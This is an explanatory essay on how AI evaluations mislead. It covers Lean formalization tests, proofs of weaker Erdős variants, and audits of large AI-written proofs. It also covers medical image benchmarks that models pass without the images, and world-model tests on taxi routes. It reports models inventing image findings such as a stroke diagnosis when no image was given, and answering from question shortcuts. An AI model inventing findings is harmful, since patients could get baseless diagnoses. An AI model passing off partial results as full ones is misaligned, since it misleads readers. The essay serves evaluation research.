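The paper reports that only 6.89% of the compiling outputs were semantically correct, meaning that they passed the tests. This figure can only apply to the Hard subset. Calculated from the published results for all 18 models, the share of compiling outputs that passed is about 8% on that subset and 51% on the full set. The full-set rate is still low, but it is far higher than the reported figure.

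BLEU, which scores an output by the word sequences it shares with the original theorem, was practically useless here. Fewer than 30% of the outputs that scored between 90 and 100 passed the tests, compared with about 30% of those that scored between 0 and 10.

The last two models in the table are specialised provers, trained on formal mathematics. Goedel-Prover-v2-32B compiled more often than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but passed less often on the full set. Kim and colleagues think such training makes models more fluent in Lean's syntax but no better at expressing the intended meaning.

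But they also conclude that specialised provers do worse on meaning than general models of similar size, which their results don't clearly support. Llama-3.1-8B is the only general model in the study known to be about the size of the small provers. DeepSeek-Prover-v2-7B beat it on both sets, and the other two small provers did slightly worse than Llama on the full set and slightly better on the Hard set.

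Compiler feedback didn't help much either. Hilbert, a method that revises its theorem over several rounds in response to Lean's error messages, passed on 5.0% of the Hard problems. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the error messages concern whether the theorem compiles, not whether it is the right theorem. The researchers tested the closed-source models, such as GPT-5, in January and February 2026, and all the models in the study are now well behind the best ones.

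### What the successor tests can miss

Later proofs test only the parts of a theorem that they use. Suppose a theorem establishes two facts about a number and every later proof uses only the first. A model could replace the second fact with something trivial and still pass.

The tests can also reject correct theorems, because in Lean a logically correct theorem doesn't generally work everywhere the original did. Kim and colleagues argue that it should, and they consider the risk minimal because the model has the required name. But a later proof may use a theorem to replace the left side of an equation with the right, so the proof can break if the model writes b = a instead of a = b, even though the mathematics is the same. Listing the hypotheses in a different order can also break it. Similarly, some software tests crashed because a correct patch had used a different function name.

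*Beyond Compilation* (2026) treats this variety as a basic difficulty in evaluating translations. It collected 227 statements from university textbooks but didn't assign any of them a single correct Lean version, because several different versions may be faithful. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem in their main experiment by giving the model the successors, which show how later proofs use the theorem. This can't eliminate the problem, though, and they report no human check of the outputs that failed. Some of the failures, perhaps many, could be false fails.

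On 122 problems from older benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's statements compiled 90.6% of the time and passed 88.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the small gap to the small number of successors, 6.5 on average. But their dataset summary gives an average of 6.7 for the Hard subset, where the gap was much larger. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of successors for most Hard problems as around 1,600, which is hard to reconcile with that average. Something else about the Hard problems must matter, and it could be the difficulty of the mathematics or of matching the form that later proofs need. Of the 389 problems, 366 come from a single undergraduate course, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

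The descriptions could also be wrong. The researchers checked ten and found no errors, but ten descriptions could all be correct even if 20% of the full set were wrong.

Finally, this method can't test a theorem that has no successors. Only about 1.4% of the theorems in these projects have none, but a newly proved famous conjecture is likely to have none either, and people most want to know that the statement is right in such cases.

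### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a huge number of problems, and AI systems have recently solved quite a few of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects the problems online. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library contains Lean statements of many of them.

One AI system, Aristotle, produced a valid Lean proof for a problem in this collection, but it proved an easier version than the one in the 1996 paper the problem came from. People noticed by comparing the proved statement with the paper. Boris Alexeev, who had run the system, agreed that it had solved a version of the problem but that the 1996 version was still open, and he accepted a plan to change the wording in the collection.

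Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe what happened when another system attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the DeepMind library. It resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems:

- Four problems were unambiguously solved. For one of these, the system disproved a weaker variant, which is a stronger result than disproving the original.
- Problem 12 has three parts, and the system settled two.
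- For problem 138, it settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed.
- Problem 741 uses the word "density", the long-run share of whole numbers that belong to a set. Some sets have no single long-run share, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The system disproved the version with exact density and proved the one with upper density. The version with lower density is still open.

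The library includes variants on purpose, so it would be wrong to describe the nine statements as mistranslations, four of which happened to turn out right. A reader would be misled only by taking "nine statements resolved" to mean "nine problems solved". For problem 741, it isn't clear that there was a single correct reading.

People can sometimes settle the wording first. Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less autonomously after feedback on an initial attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version, and Aristotle then translated the proof into Lean and fixed some minor errors.

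A paper can also come with Lean code that proves something less than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates on Xena that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could assume that the check covers the result in the title. The checks are still worth having, because three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted over a sign error.

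### Auditing Fermat's Last Theorem

The strongest case for proof checkers comes from two very large proofs that AI agents wrote in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of Claude agents spent 11 days in August formalizing the theorem. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems, so no person could read it all carefully. Andrew Wiles's original proof was only 129 pages long, yet experts took two months to find a serious gap in the first version.

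To trust the conclusion, a reader only has to understand the final statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses this theorem to argue that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. In this case, the statement is one line about powers of whole numbers, which Lean's main library, Mathlib, already defines.

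According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote that line, and the agents wrote the rest of the Lean code. Some of the agents' intermediate statements were false as first written. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

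Such mistakes waste time, but they can't make the final theorem false. If an intermediate statement is false, the kernel won't accept a proof of it. If it is true but weaker than its name suggests, the next step can't be proved from it unless the weaker version is enough. The project's versions of several famous theorems, including Ribet's, are restricted to what this proof needs, and its documentation includes a warning against citing them as the general results. Someone who went by the names alone could think the general results had been proved.

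Anthropic's team then recompiled every proof from source and confirmed that the final theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`. They derived Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from theirs. They also ran Comparator, a tool that compares the proved statement with a trusted copy and rechecks the proof with Lean's kernel. An independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

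Comparator guards against some tricks that a quick reading could miss. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that a user can call any statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator therefore requires both the statement and every definition behind it to match the trusted copy. But a person still has to check that the trusted copy is right.

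### When the definitions are long

The second proof is harder to audit. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states the theorem in one sentence. It lists three kinds of finite simple group (the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups and the groups of Lie type) and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, and says that there are no others. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to some 15,000 pages.

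In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had formalized the proof in 24 days, using about 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work turned up problems in the published arguments. Human readers had evidently missed these problems, which a proof checker could not accept. Most were small, such as typos or missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy enough that the team had to resolve them.

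The statement is one sentence long, but the Lean version has to define every group on the list. Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, in a library that AI wrote. That is about one line for every 7,700 in the proof, so checking the definitions takes far less work than reading the proof. It is still real work, and when Buzzard wrote in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

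He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel would presumably have rejected any proof of it. This reasoning works less well for definitions that are too broad. If one entry accidentally included extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the proof might even be easier. Somebody has to read the definitions to rule that out.

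Some statements need even more preparation. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions missing from Mathlib, not counting any proof.

### Auditing statements for a benchmark

A benchmark needs many statements, so checking their meaning has to be routine. For *MathAdv* (2026), a language model translated each problem into a formal statement, and the compiler checked the syntax. A second model and a human expert then compared the statement's meaning with the original problem and sent any discrepancies back for correction. Another expert made a final check.

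An auditor can look for the slips described earlier by trying small values such as 0 and 1, and by finding an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem isn't vacuous. These checks are quick, but they can't prove that a translation is faithful.

Once somebody has done this work, a proof checker can grade attempts at open problems, as it does in Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Fifty of the Lean statements came from the DeepMind library, and where the library offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. A program translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture, and Comparator checked the result. Open problems have no stored answer to compare with, so most of the metrics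 in the earlier sections couldn't have graded these attempts.

Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more, including a 1931 conjecture by Erdős that it disproved.

These scores could well understate models' mathematical ability. The benchmark gives no credit for a correct argument that a model fails to write in Lean, which can happen because the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib doesn't contain yet.

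## Medical images: correct answers without the image

Most tests of medical AI check only the final answer, whereas Lean's kernel checks every step of a model's proof. In medical visual question answering, a model receives an image, such as a chest X-ray or a microscope picture, and a question about it. The model usually picks one of several options, and the metric is accuracy, the share of its answers that match the stored ones.

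This metric seldom accepts a wrong answer, because comparing two letters is easy. But a high score is evidence that a model can read medical images only if the model needed the image to find the answer. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi et al., 2025) describes an Italian exam question for doctors that comes with photographs of a skin lesion. The text says that the patient is 73 and has several similar lesions, and that this one is brown and rough with clear margins. GPT-4o correctly identified a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, without the photographs.

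That answer is right, but the question has poor construct validity as a test of image reading. Evaluators can check for this problem with **input ablation**, which means removing part of the input (here, the image) and rerunning the test. If accuracy hardly changes, the score did not depend on that part.

### Scores with the images removed

In March 2026, researchers at Stanford University published a study of this kind. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, and two sets of questions about videos. The prompts were the same in both conditions and still referred to an image. For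 each model and benchmark, the researchers calculated a **mirage score**:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

Some of the correct answers without images are lucky guesses. A model that guesses among five options gets 20% right, so if it scores 60% with images, guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 33%. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model with 70% accuracy on them would get a mirage score of 71% by guessing at random when the images were missing. High mirage scores are therefore not directly comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of answer options.

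The average also hides large differences between models. Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to work out these figures for MicroVQA:

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

The paper states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this, since images added 37 points to its 32% accuracy without them. Images also accounted for slightly more than half of its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts come from a later experiment in the same paper, so they may be from a separate run.

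Benchmarks also differ in how much their questions depend on the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) had already removed the images from questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal. Clinicians who reviewed the two sets independently rated the JAMA questions as mostly solvable from the text.

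A large drop doesn't necessarily show that a model reads images well. GPT-4o lost 29.6 points on the NEJM questions, more than any other model in the study. Felizzi and colleagues found a similar pattern on 60 Italian exam questions, where GPT-4o lost 27.9 points when blank images replaced the real ones and three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5. They describe this as the strongest visual grounding of the four, but also report that GPT-4o lost so much largely because it refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when there is no image, but it doesn't show how well a model reads images when it has them.

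The result also depends on how the evaluator removes the image. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 400 medical questions. The model scored 56.5% with the real images, 43.5% with a plain grey image and 34.5% with no image. Its mirage score is therefore 77% with the grey image and 61% with no image.

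In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used blank images to check their own benchmark of 1,500 questions. All five models they tested lost about a quarter of their accuracy. GPT-5-mini, for example, fell from 67.7% to 50.4%. The models thus kept about 75% of their accuracy, a mirage score in the middle of the range that Asadi and colleagues found alarming. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that their benchmark can't be solved from text alone. The average mixes questions that need the image with questions that don't, so neither conclusion follows from it.

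### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

Models often didn't mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and supplied no images. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions by describing visual details without expressing doubt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90% to 100% for most models. In one of these answers, which the researchers call mirages, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of a brain scan and diagnosed a stroke.

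The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. Overall, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a frightening diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model invented a finding, because it depends only on the chosen option. Grading the explanation as well makes the test more sensitive. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each explanation with a checklist of what a good one should contain. With blank images, these scores fell by 30% to 51%, compared with about 25% for accuracy. The part of the score for describing the image fell by 41% to 76%, and the part for general medical knowledge by only 19% to 26%. The best system's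 explanations still scored 54.3 out of 100 with blank images, down from 77.8 with the real ones.

Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess.

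This evidence comes from only one model, and the new prompt also asked it to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, which could have changed the answers too. Still, benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking models to guess, and this result suggests they will probably miss some.

### Shortcuts in the questions

A question can give away its answer even when experts wrote it carefully. For *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), 12 biologists wrote questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question. A language model then put the questions into multiple-choice form. GPT-4o answered 93% of the first multiple-choice drafts correctly without the images. Often it could rule out the wrong options by general knowledge, or because they were vaguer than the right one. For example, in a question about processes inside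 a virus, one wrong option described something that happens on the virus's surface.

Burgess and colleagues built a program to remove such shortcuts. One model answered a question and described how it had found the answer, and another rewrote the question so that the same strategy would fail. The program repeated this until the first model got the question wrong or the rewriting failed. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 then dropped from 81.6% to 52.8%. GPT-4o, which had helped with the rewriting, dropped the most, from 79.7% to 46.8%, so the process probably made the benchmark slightly unfair to it. The newer models in the Stanford study got between 32% and 45% on the finished benchmark without images, while random guessing would get 22.0%, so some shortcuts remained or the models had seen the questions during training.

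Experts can't reliably spot these shortcuts by reading the questions. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of the questions asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, when chance was 20%.

To find out where the extra right answers came from, the researchers replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. This should make a question easier if its text contains a clue to the diagnosis. But GPT-5's accuracy without images fell steadily to 20.0%. The clue must therefore have been in the original combination of options, perhaps because the model remembered the published question. With the images, accuracy rose to 90.9%, since the unrelated options were easy to rule out.

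Changing the order of the options gave weaker evidence. Without images, GPT-5's score dropped to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions, and o4-mini's score didn't change.

The most extreme case is *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays. Over a third of them concern findings that are absent. Radiologists checked samples for errors, and in 200 questions they found only one that didn't match its X-ray. However, a question that matches its X-ray may still be answerable without it.

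Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model on 100,000 of the public practice questions with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base version came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written.

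The text model's result undermines an earlier claim about the benchmark. Google's MedGemma had scored 83.8% on 200 cases, and Pal and colleagues called it a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance in reading chest X-rays. But a model that can't see the images also outscored the radiologists, so beating them on these questions isn't good evidence of skill with X-rays. The result also doesn't show that a text model can diagnose chest X-rays better than a doctor. The radiologists were three residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on the same 200 cases, and they hadn't practised on 100,000 questions in the same style.

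### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called **B-Clean** for removing compromised questions from an existing benchmark. The evaluator runs every model under comparison without images, discards each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and then tests all the models with images on the rest. They applied it to three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
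|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Removing about three-quarters of the questions changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. The two models had been less than half a point apart on MedXpertQA-MM, so that swap means little. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from leading Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points to trailing it by about one. That change is harder to dismiss, though the final gap is well within the margin of error.

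The method would also shrink a perfect benchmark. Suppose every question has five options and truly needs the image. Without images, three models that guess independently each get one question in five right. A question survives only if all three guess wrong, which has a probability of

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

So B-Clean would discard 49% of the questions even though none of them had a shortcut. Some MicroVQA questions have fewer than five options, which raises the random score to 22.0% and lowers the share that survives to 0.78³, or 47%. The 240 surviving questions could then be what is left of about 506 that needed the image, nearly half the benchmark. If the models tend to guess the same option, more questions survive and the original number would be smaller, down to about 308 if their guesses were identical.

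Removing questions also affects the accuracy on those that remain. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is well below the 22% that random guessing would get on the full benchmark, and poor visual skill can't easily explain a score below chance. More likely, when GPT-5.1 can't interpret an image, it often chooses the option it would have chosen without one. B-Clean has removed every question where that option was right, so on the remaining questions it is always wrong. Questions with a wrong stored answer would also tend to remain, since a model that knows the right answer is marked wrong with or without the image.

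The published figures also show that B-Clean discarded many questions on which the image seems to have helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but only 37 of those were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. It therefore got about 604 of the discarded questions right with images, compared with 456 without, so it got at least 148 of them right only when it had the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same calculation gives at least 326. Some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses, but B-Clean removed all of these questions because another model had chosen the right option without the image.

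The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% therefore doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's score came from shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even that comparison isn't quite neutral, because the cleaning removes more right answers from a model that is good at answering from text.

A less strict filter discards fewer good questions. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only if models that aren't shown the image score at least two-thirds on it on average. With three independent guessers and five options, this rule would discard about 10% of the questions that truly need the image, instead of 49%. The paper applied it to most of 43 benchmarks, together with a filter for questions that every model got right, and removed 30% of all items.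 However, the rule keeps a question if only one model has found the shortcut or memorised the answer.

### When the image is present

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a productive cough may expect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, then use the X-ray to confirm it. The doctor would have given the same answer without the X-ray, but still used it. Asadi and colleagues accept this point and say they aren't claiming that models never use images.

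A better test is to change the image so that a different answer becomes correct. Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that supported a previously wrong option, and left the text alone. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones, when graded against the new answers. The researchers took the drop as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but noted that the new images may have been harder to read.

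The same result is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images, because it switched to the new correct answer about half the time. If it had ignored the images, it would have kept its old answers, and nearly all of those would now be wrong.

Zafar and colleagues also swapped images, replacing each with the most similar one available. This lowered the models' scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may mostly ignore medical images, or the replacements may be so similar to the originals that the old answers are still right. Chest X-rays look much alike, and the medical image pairs that the researchers built for training had an average similarity of 0.967, where 1 means identical.

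In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) degraded medical images step by step instead of removing them, and recorded when MedGemma stopped answering reliably. At that point it still gave an answer in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of image and how it was degraded, although it could have chosen "I don't know". They caution that the model may still have used the image for these answers, since a blurred X-ray may still contain useful information.

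Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model used the image, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined internal activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. They recorded these while two open models answered questions with the images present. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, and as not mirage-like if, without it, the model responded that it needed the image.

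They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the activations. On VQA-RAD, a classifier that saw one answer at a time was right roughly three-quarters of the time. One that compared a pair of answers, given to two wordings of the same question, was right at least 96% of the time.

So the activations contain information about how the model will behave without the image. It is less certain whether the model ignored the image, because the label would be the same if the image had confirmed what the text suggested. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a proxy for this reason. They also hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers directly from the text and one in which it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Rewriting the questions would help only with the first kind. They haven't tested this hypothesis by altering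 the activations.

### Why training may not prevent it

Standard training may give a model little reason to look at the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, set out the argument mathematically. During training, the model sees an image $V$ and a question $Q$, and the penalty depends on how little probability it gave to the right answer $A$. The smallest average penalty for a model that uses the image is $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer given both the question and the image. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

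$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. Take a yes-or-no question that the image always settles. If both answers are equally likely from the text, ignoring the image costs one bit. If the text already makes one answer 99% likely, it costs only 0.08 bits.

This shows only that standard training may barely penalise a model for ignoring the image, not that training rewards the model for ignoring it. Ahmed and colleagues think two other features of training make the model favour text. The language part of the model is trained on huge amounts of text before any images, so the model starts out better at answering from text than from images. The training examples also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't taught to decline to answer in those cases.

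Zafar and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version that other researchers had trained further on about 23,000 medical image questions, using rewards for correct answers. The trained version's score improved much more without images (from 34.5% to 54.8%) than with them (from 56.5% to 58.8%), though some of the gain without images may have come from learning always to pick an option.

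Zafar and colleagues then tried to correct this with a model called CORAL, which earned an extra reward for changing its answer when the original image was replaced with a similar one that had a different stored answer. CORAL's accuracy with images reached 63.3%. But when they cut the images into squares and shuffled them, CORAL kept the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. By that measure, CORAL depended less on the image than the original model did, which they report as an unfavourable result. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from familiarity with the benchmarks, since those used for training and testing overlapped.

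Ahmed and colleagues taught models to decline instead. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the models to answer only when shown the proper image. They tested this on ten base models, training some more than once. Before the training, the models gave mirage answers to 45% to 88% of the test questions with blank or wrong images, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

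The training also made the models sometimes decline good images. Across four training runs of one model, the rate of wrongful refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A model trained this way could still check only that the image fits the question and then answer from the text.

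## Street routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the map or the law

A model can pick the right diagnosis without using the X-ray, and a model trained on taxi routes can predict a legal next turn without having learned the street map. An evaluator can test the first model by removing the X-ray, but the map was never part of the second model's input, so the evaluator has to examine how that model behaves in unusual situations or look at its internal activations.

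### Predicting the next token

Language models and many scientific models learn by **next-token prediction**. The model receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a move in a game or a compass direction. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

Many researchers hope that a model that predicts sequences well has captured whatever produced them. It would then contain a **world model**, meaning a representation of the domain's states and the rules for moving between them. For a city, the states are the intersections, and the rules are which streets lead where. If this worked reliably, someone could train a model on recorded taxi rides and get a map that nobody had surveyed. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) recounts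 some early support for the idea, in which a model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, and researchers could control the model's outputs by altering that representation.

A common check is the next-token test, which measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave a simple example of how it can mislead. In their version of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if its column is full. Now take a "model" that ignores the board and picks a column at random. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of boards with no full column is

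$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

On all of these boards, any move is legal. The random model therefore passes the test more than 99% of the time, although it contains no information about the game.

The test was right to pass those moves, since each one is legal. The problem is the test's construct validity, if its score is meant to show that the model has captured the board. Vafa and colleagues also proved that a model has captured the rules completely if, in every state, it allows all the legal next tokens and no others. But a model can come very close to this standard and still be very far from capturing them.

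### Testing longer continuations

Two boards can allow the same next moves but different moves later on. Suppose that one column holds 10 discs on the first board and 20 on the second, and the boards are otherwise identical. That column has room for 990 more discs on the first board and 980 on the second, so the shortest sequence of moves that is legal on only one board is 981 moves long. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such a sequence exists for any two different states, as long as the domain has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and no duplicate states.

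Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. The **compression** test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one intersection, and checks that the model allows the same continuations after both. The **distinction** test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks that the continuations the model allows differ where the valid ones do.

Let $T$ be the set of continuations that are really legal from the first state but not from the second, and $M$ the set that the model accepts after the first sequence but not after the second. In practice, the model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. Let $T_{\min}$ and $M_{\min}$ be the shortest members of each set, leaving out any that merely extend a shorter member. Then

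$$\text{recall} = \frac{|T_{\min} \cap M|}{|T_{\min}|}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M_{\min} \cap T|}{|M_{\min}|}$$

Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real. In the compression test, both sequences lead to the same state, so there are no real differences. Precision is 1 if the model treats the sequences as equivalent and 0 if it distinguishes them in any way.

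The random Connect-4 model accepts every continuation on every board. It would therefore get a perfect compression score, but its recall on the distinction test is 0.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW". One set of routes used the shortest paths, another used the shortest paths on maps with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and the third used random walks. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, from scratch on each set.

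All three models named a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. Given a start and destination that had not appeared together in training, they produced valid routes in 96% to 99% of cases, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model really were the shortest. The researchers could also usually read the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations. The new tests gave much lower scores:

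| Training routes | Intersection read correctly | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers had each model generate 6,400 routes between randomly chosen points, then used a program to reconstruct the street map those routes implied. The program used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route contained an illegal turn. Even the random-walk model's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others.

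A few scattered errors could also produce an odd map, so the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from those routes. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

They then tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. These are the shares of routes that remained valid:

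| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest-path routes averaged about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of the rides would have had one. Most of those rides must have failed. The random-walk model did much better, presumably because its training routes included many places that a sensible route would avoid.

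The contrast was similar in Othello. The older checks had rated two models about equally, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. On compression, the championship model scored 0.00 and the synthetic model scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

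### A map with a weak position signal

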